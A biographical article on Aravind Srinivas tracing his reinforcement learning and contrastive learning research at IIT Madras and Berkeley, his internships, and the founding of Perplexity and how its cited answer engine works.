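# Aravind Srinivas: from IIT Madras and Berkeley to chief executive of Perplexity

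## Electrical engineering and first research at IIT Madras, 2012 to 2017

Aravind Srinivas is an Indian computer scientist and the chief executive of Perplexity, whose AI search service answers questions in prose with citations. He studied electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in Chennai, earned a doctorate in machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Perplexity in 2022.

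Srinivas's research at Madras was in reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. His research also makes repeated use of neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple arithmetic units. Training tunes a network's adjustable numbers until its outputs are right. Between input and output, the network turns raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a compact set of numbers called a representation. Perplexity depends on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and can then write answers.

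Much of that work started from the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a system from the London laboratory DeepMind that learned to play Atari 2600 video games from the screen image and the score. For each situation s and action a, DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

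where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The policy follows from the estimates: take the action with the highest Q, with an occasional random move for the sake of exploration.

### How he came to machine learning

The earliest account of this period is in Srinivas (2017), *Structured Policy Learning*, his thesis for a combined bachelor's and master's degree. In it he thanks Varun Gangal, a student in the next room, who introduced him to machine learning towards the end of his second year. Srinivas writes that he had "zero idea of what to do in life" at the time, and he doubts he would have entered the field without Gangal. The combined degree normally takes five years, so a thesis dated May 2017 puts his arrival in 2012.

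Later accounts begin with a different event but are broadly consistent with the earlier one. NDTV quotes Srinivas calling a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, "my entry into AI". Priya (2025), in the second-hand profile *Aravind Srinivas and Perplexity AI*, writes that a roommate pointed him to Kaggle. This roommate may well have been Gangal. Priya also mentions an internship in Bangalore on recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or films to users.

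Profiles of Srinivas often repeat his story that he missed a transfer to computer science by 0.01 of a grade point. *‘I was depressed’* (Adhikary, 2024) quotes him from a podcast, *The Aarthi & Sriram Show*, explaining that IIT lets students change branch after the first semester if their grade average is high enough, "and I missed that by 0.01". A machine transcript of the same interview gives the figure as 0.1, but it also renders ChatGPT as "Chad GPT" and Perplexity as "Purple AI", so 0.01 is more likely. Either figure rests on his memory, not on a grade record. An alumni page (IIT Madras, 2024) confirms the failed switch in his words but doesn't give the margin.

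Retellings also tend to merge two disappointments. Srinivas first failed to get into computer science through the entrance examination, then missed a later transfer by 0.01. McDowell (2025) published a conversation in which a student interviewer at Stanford, reading from an answer generated by Perplexity, told him he had missed "getting into computer science" by that margin. He moved on to her next question without confirming or correcting the claim.

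By his account on *The Aarthi & Sriram Show*, the setback led him to teach himself Python through online lectures and programming contests, though he told IIT Madras that a class there deserved some of the credit. In his third year he took the computer science department's machine learning course. The professor warned him that electrical engineers did badly in it, but he came top, helped by the linear algebra, probability and signal processing he had studied for his own degree. He traded his laboratory desk for graphics cards that older students were using for games, and ran experiments on them in his hostel. His professor then told him to reproduce DeepMind's Atari result and build on it in his research.

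Balaraman Ravindran of the computer science department guided Srinivas's thesis, with Kaushik Mitra of electrical engineering as co-guide. In it, Srinivas thanks Ravindran for keeping faith in him when he was "slow and not too successful" in their first project together. Ravindran also supported his stay as a visiting student in Yoshua Bengio's deep learning laboratory in Montreal, where Srinivas worked closely with Sherjil Ozair. Bengio later wrote a letter for his doctoral applications, including the one that got him into Berkeley.

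In 2016 he wrote a workshop paper with Ozair and Bengio on speeding up DQN with recordings of skilled play, which came from a DQN agent that had already learned the game. Training added a penalty to the usual Q-learning error whenever the new agent's preferred action differed from the recorded one. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, a 2017 DeepMind paper by Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, names it as the work closest to their own. Their system used recordings of human play and a different penalty, and it trained on the recordings before its first game. Over the first million steps it outscored a strong version of DQN on 41 of 42 games.

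Srinivas's early work appears under other forms of his name. He is "L Aravind Srinivas" on the title page of the thesis and "Aravind S. Lakshminarayanan" on the papers of 2016 and 2017. ML Anthology's page *Lakshminarayanan, Aravind S* lists three conference papers from 2017.

### Choosing how long to act

The thesis combines three projects in which the agent decides on something larger than a single button press. Srinivas led the one on timing.

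DQN repeats every action it chooses for four frames of the game, which suits some situations badly. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, a submarine that is deep down and short of oxygen should keep rising, while one with enemies coming at several depths has to change course quickly. In *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016) let the agent choose how long to repeat an action together with the action itself. They listed every action twice, once with a length of 4 frames and once with 20. Q-learning runs over this longer list as before, but the network needs twice as many outputs, which for Seaquest means 36 instead of 18.

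In the thesis Srinivas added a fourth game for DQN, and tried the idea on a second algorithm, A3C, which learns a policy directly from many copies of the agent playing at once. The average scores were:

| Game | DQN, fixed length | DQN, two lengths | A3C, fixed length | A3C, two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 5,450 | 10,458 | 1,769 | 2,048 |
| Space Invaders | 1,189 | 2,796 | 603 | 2,220 |
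| Alien | 2,085 | 3,114 | 1,441 | 2,722 |
| Enduro | 707 | 1,002 | 0.77 | 497 |
| Q*bert | not tested | not tested | 21,185 | 21,405 |

Both DQN columns come from equally large networks, so extra capacity does not explain the gap. Nor does long repetition alone, since DQN scored 1,707 on Seaquest and 124 on Enduro when every action was repeated for 20 frames. The trained agent chose the long repetition in 68 to 79 per cent of its decisions, depending on the game.

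The comparison favours the new method in one respect, because Srinivas measured training in decisions rather than frames. An agent that picks 20 frames about 70 per cent of the time plays roughly 15 frames per decision, against 4 for the ordinary DQN, so it probably played much more of each game in the same number of decisions. Srinivas also remarked that A3C became 645 times better on Enduro, but the ratio is that large mostly because the starting score was close to zero.

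The two lengths were a stopgap, since allowing more lengths would multiply the outputs again. In *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017), one part of the policy picks the action and another picks the number of steps from a set of allowed lengths. Srinivas says he introduced the idea and ran the simple demonstrations, while Sahil Sharma led the more practical second paper, though the 2016 paper lists the two as equal contributors. Neither he nor Sharma gave the DQN agent a way to stop a long action when something unexpected happened, which the thesis leaves to later work.

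Other researchers continued this work. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites both papers and gives a theoretical justification for repeating actions in tasks whose situations change gradually. *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the conference version of the first of those two papers.

### Finding useful moves between clusters

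Repeating one action is a limited kind of plan. The second project tried to automatically find "options", which are sequences of different actions that move the agent from one region of a task to another.

In a building with three rooms, for example, most steps keep the agent in the same room and only a few pass through a doorway, so a table of which situation leads to which falls into three clusters. The project used PCCA+, a clustering method that researchers had developed for molecular dynamics. It gives each situation a degree of membership in every cluster. To travel from room A to room B, the agent favours actions that raise its membership in B. The chance of ending the option at a given spot is the logarithm of the membership in A divided by the logarithm of the membership in B, capped at 1. That chance is about 5 per cent where the memberships are 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and 100 per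 cent at the doorway, where both are 0.5.

A video game has far too many possible screens for such a table. The version in the thesis first collects play from a partly trained DQN, then trains a network to predict the next frame from the frames so far and the agent's action. The network represents each screen internally as 2,048 numbers. The method uses these numbers to group similar screens into a manageable number of clusters, then applies PCCA+ to the table of moves between clusters. The agent learns when to use each option through a further round of Q-learning. The only Atari game tested was Seaquest, where one of the options the program found corresponded to surfacing for oxygen.

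Peeyush Kumar had proposed the original method for small problems, and Ramnandan Krishnamurthy had tried to scale it up with DQN's own representation. Srinivas contributed the video prediction network, which he reports gave better clusters. The three presented the work at a 2016 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. A year later, he acknowledged that the method needed a half-trained player to start and that its clustering step could not be trained together with the rest. In his closing chapter, he suggested that other approaches to the problem might be more viable.

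### Mixing old solutions with a new one

An agent that has learned several tasks should learn the next one faster, but what it learned before can also interfere. Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues (2015) explain their approach to this problem with a tennis analogy in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. A beginner with two teachers, one strong on the forehand and one on the backhand, should copy whichever teacher is better at the shot required, and practise alone the shots that neither can play.

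Let K₁ to K_N be the solutions to N earlier tasks, and K₀ a beginner network that starts from nothing. In situation s the agent acts on the weighted sum

$$K_{\text{mix}}(s) = w_0(s)\,K_0(s) + w_1(s)\,K_1(s) + \dots + w_N(s)\,K_N(s)$$

where the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose two old solutions value a move at 2 and 10, the beginner values it at 4, and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The mixture then values the move at 0.2 + 8 + 0.4 = 8.6. A separate "attention network" looks at the situation and sets the weights, so they can change from one moment to the next. The old solutions stay frozen. The beginner learns from everything the mixture does, including moves that came mainly from the old solutions, and can gradually take over from them.

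To test the weighting, Srinivas trained two flawed experts at the table tennis game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. One DQN had the upper quadrant on its own side of the screen blacked out, and the other had the lower quadrant blacked out. They averaged 9.2 and 8. An attention network mixing the two, with no beginner involved, reached 17.2 after 250,000 frames of training. On Breakout, experts blind to the lower left and the lower right scored 42.2 and 39.8, and the mixture scored 94.5. The weights changed with the ball's position, which is consistent with the network choosing the expert that could see it.

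These experiments demonstrate the method clearly, but in a situation designed to suit it, where the two experts' weaknesses do not overlap. In harder tests, Srinivas included a Pong player trained to lose with sign-reversed rewards, and the attention network learned to ignore it. The helpful expert in these tests had usually mastered the task already, and Srinivas concedes that one could then simply try each player and favour the best. He therefore ran a version with a half-trained Pong player that averaged 8, and the mixture still learned faster than a network starting from scratch. Each learning curve averages only two runs.

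Janarthanan Rajendran had already worked out how to mix policies on toy problems. Srinivas writes that his part was to mix value estimates, such as DQN's Q, which extended the method to Atari games. The paper lists the two as equal contributors. The paper covers only tasks with the same situations and actions, and the thesis gives transfer between less similar tasks as the next step.

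## Doctoral research at Berkeley and three internships, 2017 to 2021

Srinivas started his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and completed it in the summer of 2021. His dissertation, *Representation Learning for Perception and Control* (Lakshminarayanan, 2021), brings together four papers, two on recognising images and two on reinforcement learning. In the acknowledgements, he writes that John Canny, a computer science professor, admitted him, and that Pieter Abbeel, who works on robot learning, agreed to a trial period and became his adviser. He also credits Canny with suggesting in 2017 that he try contrastive learning for robotics, a technique that became central to the dissertation.

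During his doctorate, Srinivas interned at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Some biographies describe all three internships as jobs. A Milken Institute speaker page describes him as "working as a research scientist at OpenAI, Google, and DeepMind" before Perplexity, and Lex Fridman's introduction in his podcast's *Transcript for Aravind Srinivas* also doesn't clearly separate internships from jobs. Only the OpenAI part is right, because he returned there as an employee after his doctorate. His papers with DeepMind and Google colleagues list Berkeley as his affiliation.

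### The turn to unlabelled data

Srinivas arrived from Madras with a background in reinforcement learning. John Schulman, a former student of Abbeel's, worked with him during his first year and hosted him at OpenAI in 2018. Srinivas credits Schulman with shaping his idea of what research is worth doing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, persuaded him to switch to unsupervised (or self-supervised) learning, in which a network learns representations from unlabelled data by solving a task made from the data itself.

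In his dissertation, Srinivas argues for unsupervised learning with an analogy from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning from labelled examples is the icing and reinforcement learning (RL) is the cherry. The reasoning is that raw data contains far more to learn from than labels or occasional rewards do. Srinivas recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this view was controversial in 2016, when "everyone wanted to do RL", and with hindsight called it "literally the recipe for ChatGPT".

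Srinivas also took a working style from Sutskever, which he sums up as "minimal innovation for maximum results, scale, compute". He got his first experience of large-scale training while working on Flow++, a generative model (one that learns to produce new data), with Peter Chen and Jonathan Ho as mentors.

Canny had already suggested contrastive learning, and Sherjil Ozair, a collaborator from Montreal, pointed Srinivas to a paper on one form of it, Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC), by Aaron van den Oord of DeepMind. Srinivas spent a night reading the paper at a 2018 conference in Sweden, then ran into van den Oord the next day and questioned him about it. Van den Oord and Oriol Vinyals hosted him at DeepMind the following summer, and he spent the internship scaling up and improving CPC.

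### Recognising images from few labels

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two views of one item and different representations to views of different items. In CPC, the views are overlapping patches cut from a picture in a grid. One network turns each patch into a representation, and another uses only the patches above a certain row to predict the representation of a patch further down. It then has to pick the true patch from a set that includes patches from elsewhere in the picture and from other pictures. This training needs no labels, and the network does well only if it learns which things tend to appear below others.

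In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) made this task harder. Their version, CPCv2, predicts each patch from below, left and right as well as from above. It also alters every patch separately, for example by removing two of the three colour channels, so that the network cannot solve the task by following a straight edge from one patch into the next. They also enlarged the network and replaced batch normalisation, a common training aid that seemed to leak information between patches.

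The team measured progress on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A simple classifier on top of the original CPC representation had identified the right category 48.7 per cent of the time, and CPCv2 raised this to 71.5 per cent. The main test was performance with few labels. Given labels for 1 per cent of the photographs, the best conventional network included the right category in its top five guesses 44.1 per cent of the time. A network built on CPCv2 did so 78.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the conventional network did with five times as many labels.

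The larger network in the comparison had more than 500 million parameters, and the smaller one had about 60 million. Hénaff and colleagues therefore trained the larger network on labels alone, and it did no better than the smaller one. They report that result only for the full set of labels, so it is unclear how much size contributed when only 1 per cent of the labels were used. Srinivas acknowledges in the dissertation that other contrastive methods soon overtook CPCv2, but he claims priority for showing on ImageNet that contrastive training reduces the number of labels needed.

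### CURL

A program that controls a simulated robot learns much faster from exact joint angles and speeds than from pictures of the robot. The pictures contain much of the same information, so a good enough representation should close the gap. In a one-to-one meeting, Srinivas and Abbeel realized that contrastive learning might produce such a representation. Srinivas wrote up the design and began work with Michael Laskin, another member of Abbeel's group. *CURL: Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) presented the result.

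CURL compares whole observations instead of patches. In the robot tasks, an observation is a stack of three consecutive frames, which lets the agent see motion. At each training step, the program draws 512 observations from the agent's stored experience. It cuts two random 84-pixel-wide squares from each 100-pixel-wide observation, placing each square at the same position in all three frames to preserve the motion. The two crops of one observation form a matching pair, and crops of the other 511 observations serve as mismatches.

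The main network turns one crop into a representation q, the "query". A slowly changing copy of the network turns the other into k, the "key". Training never adjusts the copy directly. After each step its parameters θₖ move a little towards the parameters θ_q of the main network:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow 0.95\,\theta_k + 0.05\,\theta_q$$

This gives the main network a steadier target than it would have if both sides changed at full speed. The program then scores each query against each key with the product qᵀWk, where W is a table of numbers that it also learns. The contrastive loss for one query is

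$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where s₊ is the score of the matching key and the sᵢ are the scores of the mismatches. The fraction is the probability that the program assigns to the right match.

If the match scores 3 and two mismatches score 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1. The match then gets a probability of 20.1 / 23.8, or about 0.84, and the loss is about 0.17. If all three scores were equal, the probability would be a third and the loss about 1.10. Training lowers the loss by raising the score for two crops of the same observation relative to the scores for crops of different observations. The two matching crops show the same robot in the same pose but are cut at different positions, so the network learns to keep the pose and ignore the position of the cut.

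The query also goes to the reinforcement learning algorithm, which uses it to choose actions and estimate future reward. Both objectives therefore train the same representation, and they are weighted equally in the robot tasks. Those tasks use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns estimates like DQN's Q alongside a separate policy and can handle continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint.

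Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks with a maximum score of about 1,000. After 100,000 simulator steps, CURL's median score over six tasks was 560, 1.9 times the 296 of Dreamer, a leading method that learns a model of its world and plans with it. A closer rival, a method by Denis Yarats and colleagues that trains the network to reconstruct its input, had a median of about 351, and CURL's score was 1.6 times that. By 500,000 steps CURL reached 914, close to the 923 of SAC when SAC was given joint angles and speeds directly instead of images. CURL was the first image-based method to come so near, although it still lagged on the harder tasks.

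The gains on Atari were smaller. After about two hours' worth of play on each of 26 games, CURL's median score was 17.5 per cent on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. An efficient version of DQN without the contrastive loss had 16.1 per cent, and SimPLe, which learns a model of the game, had 14.4. SimPLe had a higher mean, 44.3 per cent to CURL's 38.1. In the published scores, CURL beat the efficient DQN on 18 games, although the figure given in the paper's text is 19.

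### How much the cropping did by itself

CURL passes its cropped images to the reinforcement learning algorithm as well as to the contrastive loss. Cropping is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes. It was therefore unclear whether the contrastive loss or the cropping deserved the credit. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, with Srinivas as the last-listed author, removed the contrastive loss and kept the augmentation. They called the method RAD. These are the average scores after 100,000 steps:

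| Task | SAC from images | Dreamer | CURL | RAD | SAC from joint angles and speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 | 341 | 767 | 856 | 811 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 200 | 326 | 582 | 828 | 835 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 | 314 | 538 | 826 | 746 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 | 235 | 299 | 447 | 616 |
| Walker, walk | 127 | 277 | 403 | 504 | 891 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 97 | 246 | 769 | 840 | 746 |

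RAD beat CURL on all six tasks, and on three of them it also beat the version of SAC that does not use images. At about the same time, Ilya Kostrikov, Yarats and Rob Fergus independently found that augmentation could produce such results.

The table is slightly weaker evidence against the contrastive loss than it appears, because RAD also changed the augmentation on every task except Walker. It places the whole image at a random position in a larger black frame instead of cropping it. On Walker, where both methods crop, the gap of about 100 points is smaller than RAD's variation between runs, and by 500,000 steps it had shrunk to 16 points (918 against 902).

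Laskin and colleagues also examined why cropping works so well. A crop shifts the image and hides its edges, and when they tested the two effects separately, nearly all the benefit came from the shift. In some tasks, a frame only two pixels larger than the image was enough. Maps of the network's activity suggest a reason. Without augmentation, the network for the walking robot responded mainly to one knee, but with cropping it responded to the outline of the whole body.

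Augmentation doesn't always help. In tests on video game levels the agent hadn't trained on, cropping the images raised the BigFish score from 1.9 to 5.4 after training on 100 levels, more than the unaugmented agent scored after training on 200. But rotating the images cut the StarPilot score from 18.0 to 9.7, and no augmentation made much difference on Jumper, where the agent has to cope with new maps.

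RAD's results imply that most of CURL's headline advantage came from its crops, though the contrastive loss has some effect of its own. When Srinivas fed uncropped images to the reinforcement learning algorithm and used crops only for the contrastive loss, the median gain over plain SAC was 1.7 times at 500,000 steps, compared with about four times for RAD. The RAD team explains that RAD optimises only the reward, which the benchmark also measures, while CURL has to optimise two objectives.

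They still saw a use for CURL where rewards are rare or absent, because its loss doesn't need them. The best evidence is an experiment Srinivas singles out in his dissertation, in which he trained the image-processing layers with the contrastive loss alone, without any reward signal. The agent still did nearly as well as possible on most tasks, though not on Cheetah. He thought such systems might learn this way in future. RAD became a standard point of comparison. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, includes it, but with greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels instead of crops.

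### Self-attention at Google Brain

Quoc Le hosted Srinivas at Google Brain, probably in 2020, and stressed to him the importance of data augmentation. Srinivas also worked there with Ashish Vaswani, one of the inventors of the Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Vaswani taught him to design networks around what the hardware does efficiently.

The Transformer's main operation is self-attention, which updates each part of the input using a weighted combination of all the parts. Image networks of the time relied mostly on convolution, which combines each point with its immediate neighbours, typically in a 3 × 3 square, so linking distant parts of an image takes many layers. Self-attention links them in one layer, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of points. An image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has about a million points and so about a trillion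 pairs.

Srinivas, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Bottleneck Transformers for Visual Recognition*, let convolutions shrink the image first. They took ResNet, a standard convolutional network, and replaced only its last three 3 × 3 convolutions with self-attention. By that stage the image is down to a grid of 64 × 64 points or smaller, which means about 17 million pairs at most. Each point i produces a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and its output is a weighted average of all the values:

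$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot r_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m + q_i \cdot r_{im}}}$$

Here rᵢⱼ encodes the position of point j relative to point i, so the weight depends on both what is at j and where j lies.

The main test was COCO, a collection of photographs in which programs have to find objects and trace their outlines. With a 50-layer ResNet, the change raised the score for locating objects from 42.1 to 43.6 out of 100, above the 43.3 of an ordinary 101-layer ResNet. The altered network had fewer parameters, 20.8 million compared with 25.5 million, but each training step took about 1.3 times as long. It also had to be trained for longer, as the gain was only 0.4 points after a short run. The largest version scored 44.4 for outlines, just above the previous best comparable result of 44.2.

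The design helped less with classifying whole photographs. Under ordinary training on ImageNet, the 50-layer version improved accuracy by just 0.2 points. The largest version reached 84.7 per cent, matching a leading convolutional network while running up to 1.64 times faster, but Srinivas and colleagues found that purely convolutional networks remained the better choice below about 83 per cent. They acknowledged that "there is no novelty in its construction" and recommended the design for its simplicity. Google's Vision Transformer, which appeared at around the same time and relies on self-attention throughout, became better known.

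### Control as sequence prediction

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Srinivas's last year at Berkeley, applied Transformers to reinforcement learning. It lists him and Igor Mordatch as joint advisers, though he left it out of his dissertation. The system learns from recordings of past behaviour without estimating Q. It treats each recording as a sequence of situations, actions and "returns-to-go", meaning the reward still to come, and trains a Transformer to predict the next action. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high return, and the network predicts the actions that would normally go with it. On Atari games, simulated robots and a key-fetching task, the system matched or beat the best methods of 2021 that learned from recordings without modelling the world.

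*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still gives Decision Transformers their own chapter. Their central limitation, according to the textbook, is in "trajectory stitching", or joining the good parts of different recordings. If one recording shows a good route from A to B and another shows a good route from B to C, Q-learning can combine them, because the value it learns for B carries over to every route that passes through B. A Decision Transformer imitates whole sequences, so it may never combine the two routes. The textbook also covers later variants that try to fix this, including QDT and Elastic DT.

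## OpenAI and the founding of Perplexity, 2021 to 2023

Srinivas returned to OpenAI as a research scientist in September 2021, soon after finishing at Berkeley, and stayed for about a year. Torre's *Aravind Srinivas*, an unverified CV on a jobs site, has him there until August 2022. Denis Yarats, who founded Perplexity with him, remembers him leaving around June in Unusual Ventures' *Perplexity’s product-market fit journey* (2024). The record of what Srinivas did at OpenAI is thin. The CV offers one line, "Research on language and diffusion generative models", and names no paper or product. (Diffusion models make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.)

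In early 2023, Srinivas explained why he left OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *In Search of Truth w/ Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity AI*. He said that two products built on language models, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot and the writing tool Jasper, had begun to earn real money. He had also watched OpenAI turn its image generator, DALL-E, into something anyone could use, through a lot of work on marketing and design, and concluded that "this is no longer a researcher's world". He also thought some colleagues were better than he was at individual research, which was his role at OpenAI, and he expected to be good at leading a team, though he admitted he hadn't proved it.

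His model was Larry Page, who turned doctoral research into Google. According to Foundation Capital's *How Perplexity.ai Is Pioneering The Future Of Search*, during his 2019 internship Srinivas spent evenings in DeepMind's library reading about Google's early days. He also took from Page a test for choosing a business. Better AI should improve the product and so bring in more users, whose data should then improve the AI.

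### The co-founders

Srinivas and Yarats met because they had published nearly the same research. Yarats was then studying reinforcement learning at Facebook's AI laboratory. He recalls that the two papers came out independently in the middle of 2020, and Contrary Research reports that the two men first made contact by email. Neither man names the papers, but they are almost certainly RAD and *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, which Yarats wrote with Kostrikov and Fergus. Both appeared in late April 2020. Srinivas told McDowell's Stanford audience that the papers came out a day apart, while Yarats's interviewer said two days, with Yarats's paper first. Yarats then spent time in Abbeel's group at Berkeley. He and Srinivas discussed working together, but "nothing really came out of it" until 2022, when Yarats left Facebook's parent company, Meta, and became Perplexity's chief technology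 officer.

Srinivas and Yarats were both researchers, and they wanted a third founder who was stronger in engineering and product work. Yarats recruited Johnny Ho, a former colleague from the question-and-answer site Quora. Ho had won the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and had worked as a trader. He had no background in AI, but this didn't worry Srinivas, who pointed out in No Priors' *How do we go from search engines to answer engines?* that OpenAI had built its language models with physicists and with engineers from Dropbox and Stripe. Huxiu's *3个90后创业4年，公司估值2000亿* (2026), a Chinese business article, credits Ho with the ranking and back-end systems and gives his title as chief strategy officer. Srinivas has also named him as one of two people leading design and product.

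Andy Konwinski, the fourth founder, had already co-founded the data company Databricks. Srinivas says Konwinski helped incorporate Perplexity and get it going, and Huxiu reports that he did not join full-time. That may be why Srinivas sometimes mentions only Yarats and Ho when he tells the founding story.

### From databases to web search

Srinivas first pitched a search engine in a pair of smart glasses, which would give results for whatever the wearer looked at. Elad Gil, the first investor to offer him money, told him that this would take far more people and capital than he had, and that he should start with something narrower. Gil also suggested turning plain questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the founders took up that project in July 2022. Yarats recalls that they also chose it because they expected nobody to fund a search engine, which they had wanted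 to build from the start.

A database of who follows whom on Twitter can answer a question such as which accounts both Lex Fridman and Elon Musk follow, but only if someone writes a query that finds the names on both men's lists. The founders wrote many pairs of questions and queries by hand. For each new question, their program found the most similar pairs and showed them to an OpenAI model, which wrote a new query. The program then ran the query and tried again if the database returned an error.

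They had picked SQL because it has only a few kinds of statement, so they thought a model would make fewer mistakes in it than in a general language such as Python. That idea "turned out to be wrong", Srinivas said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The market was also difficult. Companies with enough data to need the tool were often locked into Snowflake or Databricks, smaller ones could manage with spreadsheets, and every customer stored its data differently. The founders also built connections to the sales programs Salesforce and HubSpot but never released them. Srinivas blamed academic habits for the scattered effort, since a researcher can hedge with several side projects but a start-up has to concentrate. To help him find what to concentrate on, Nat Friedman, another early investor, told him to count a week as failed if the company had learned nothing new by Friday.

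For a demonstration, they loaded Twitter data into their database. Twitter offered special access to academic researchers, and Srinivas told Fridman that the founders would "create all these fake academic accounts", using generated phone numbers and research proposals written by GPT. 404 Media later reported this as Perplexity's origin story. Yarats, in his version, mentions downloading the data through Twitter's API but not the false applications. Srinivas told the story as an example of resourcefulness, but by his account the company's first successful product also depended on deceiving Twitter.

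The demonstration worked very well on investors. Srinivas and Yarats waited for hours outside Yann LeCun's office at New York University, then let him search his own tweets and followers. By Srinivas's account, LeCun decided to invest within ten minutes. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked for a slide deck, Srinivas sent him a link to the product instead. Srinivas concluded that people respond to seeing something that was impossible before. He also found that well-known backers made engineers willing to hear a recruiting pitch. The public version, Bird SQL, came out in December 2022 and got a burst of traffic when Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, tweeted about it. But Elon Musk had just bought Twitter, and Srinivas expected him to restrict access to the data.

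The product that lasted began as an internal tool. The first employee asked for health insurance, which Srinivas knew nothing about, and Google's results were full of advertising, so the founders connected a language model to their Slack chat and asked it instead. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Gunning for Google with Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas*, Srinivas says the bot made things up until they added web search. Yarats dates the bot to around October 2022 but remembers it combining search and a language model from the beginning. In Practical AI's *The perplexities of information retrieval*, he describes a sudden improvement that autumn, when he switched to DaVinci 3, a new OpenAI model. He asked his old questions again and found it much better at judging what to say and what to leave out.

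OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and users soon complained that they couldn't tell where its information came from. Perplexity's internal tool already gave sources. The team built a website on top of it in two days and released it on 7 December, "as a joke" according to Yarats. It answered one question at a time, taking several seconds to produce about three sentences. Many early visitors typed in their own Twitter handles and shared the results, which were partly invented and often funny.

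Srinivas expected interest to fade over Christmas, but traffic rose. This was better evidence of demand than the launch had been, since people have little reason to look up their own names every day. A week into January the company added follow-up questions, and Yarats says it then abandoned about four months of work on SQL to concentrate on search.

### How one question becomes an answer

Perplexity calls its service an answer engine, meaning that it returns a written answer with citations instead of a list of links. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents fetched for that question. The founders had questions like what a patient pays on a $3,000 bill if the plan has a $1,000 deductible and 20 per cent coinsurance.

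The system first searches the web and ranks the pages it finds. Perplexity initially relied on other companies' search engines (Srinivas has mentioned Google and Bing) and later began building its own index. He says the ranking gives more weight to generally reliable sites by using "a more modern version of PageRank", Google's original method of scoring a page by the links that point to it.

Most of the text on those pages is irrelevant, so the system picks out useful paragraphs. One might define the deductible as the amount the patient pays before the insurer pays anything, and another might define coinsurance as the patient's share of the rest. The system then gives the question and the paragraphs to a language model and instructs it to write a concise answer, citing a source for each sentence. The model can write that the patient pays the first $1,000, citing one page, and 20 per cent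 of the remaining $2,000, citing the other. The total is $1,400, which a reader can check by opening both pages.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation lets the model add information from its training. Perplexity has a stricter rule that the model should use only what the search found, and should say so if that isn't enough. Yarats says the company also trains its models to decline to answer when they lack support. In 2023 the service applied the rule so literally that if a user asked it "who are you?", it searched the web.

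Srinivas told Fridman that the system could still go wrong in four ways. In the insurance example, the model may misinterpret good paragraphs and take 20 per cent of the whole bill. The index may hold last year's version of a page. The system may pass entire pages to the model, including figures for another plan that could lead to a wrong answer. Or the search may find nothing relevant, in which case a good model should report that. Better models help most with the first and last problems, while stale pages need a better index.

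### The citation principle and its measured accuracy

Srinivas traces the design to advice he received when writing his first paper, that every sentence should rest on a citation or the paper's own experiments and that anything else is opinion. He and Yarats asked what would happen if a chatbot had to follow the same rule. Srinivas argues that the rule makes the model more accurate, because it can say only what it finds, and lets users check its answers. He told No Priors that Perplexity was "citation first" rather than a chatbot with references added afterwards.

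The comparison with academic writing has a weak point, because a careful researcher reads a source before deciding what it supports, while a language model can attach a real link to a sentence that the page doesn't back up. Even correct citations can add up to a false answer. Srinivas gave the example of two people called Elad Gil, an investor and a doctor, whom a summary might merge into one person even though each sentence had a genuine source. His remedy at the time was to let users remove irrelevant sources, which helps only if they notice the mistake. He has been open about the problem, telling Fridman "I'm not saying it's foolproof". He answered "More than you think" when his Stanford interviewer read out a question about whether Perplexity is ever wrong.

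Perplexity cites sources consistently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that only one of 380 Perplexity answers lacked a citation, compared with 27 answers from Google's AI Overviews and 55 from ChatGPT.

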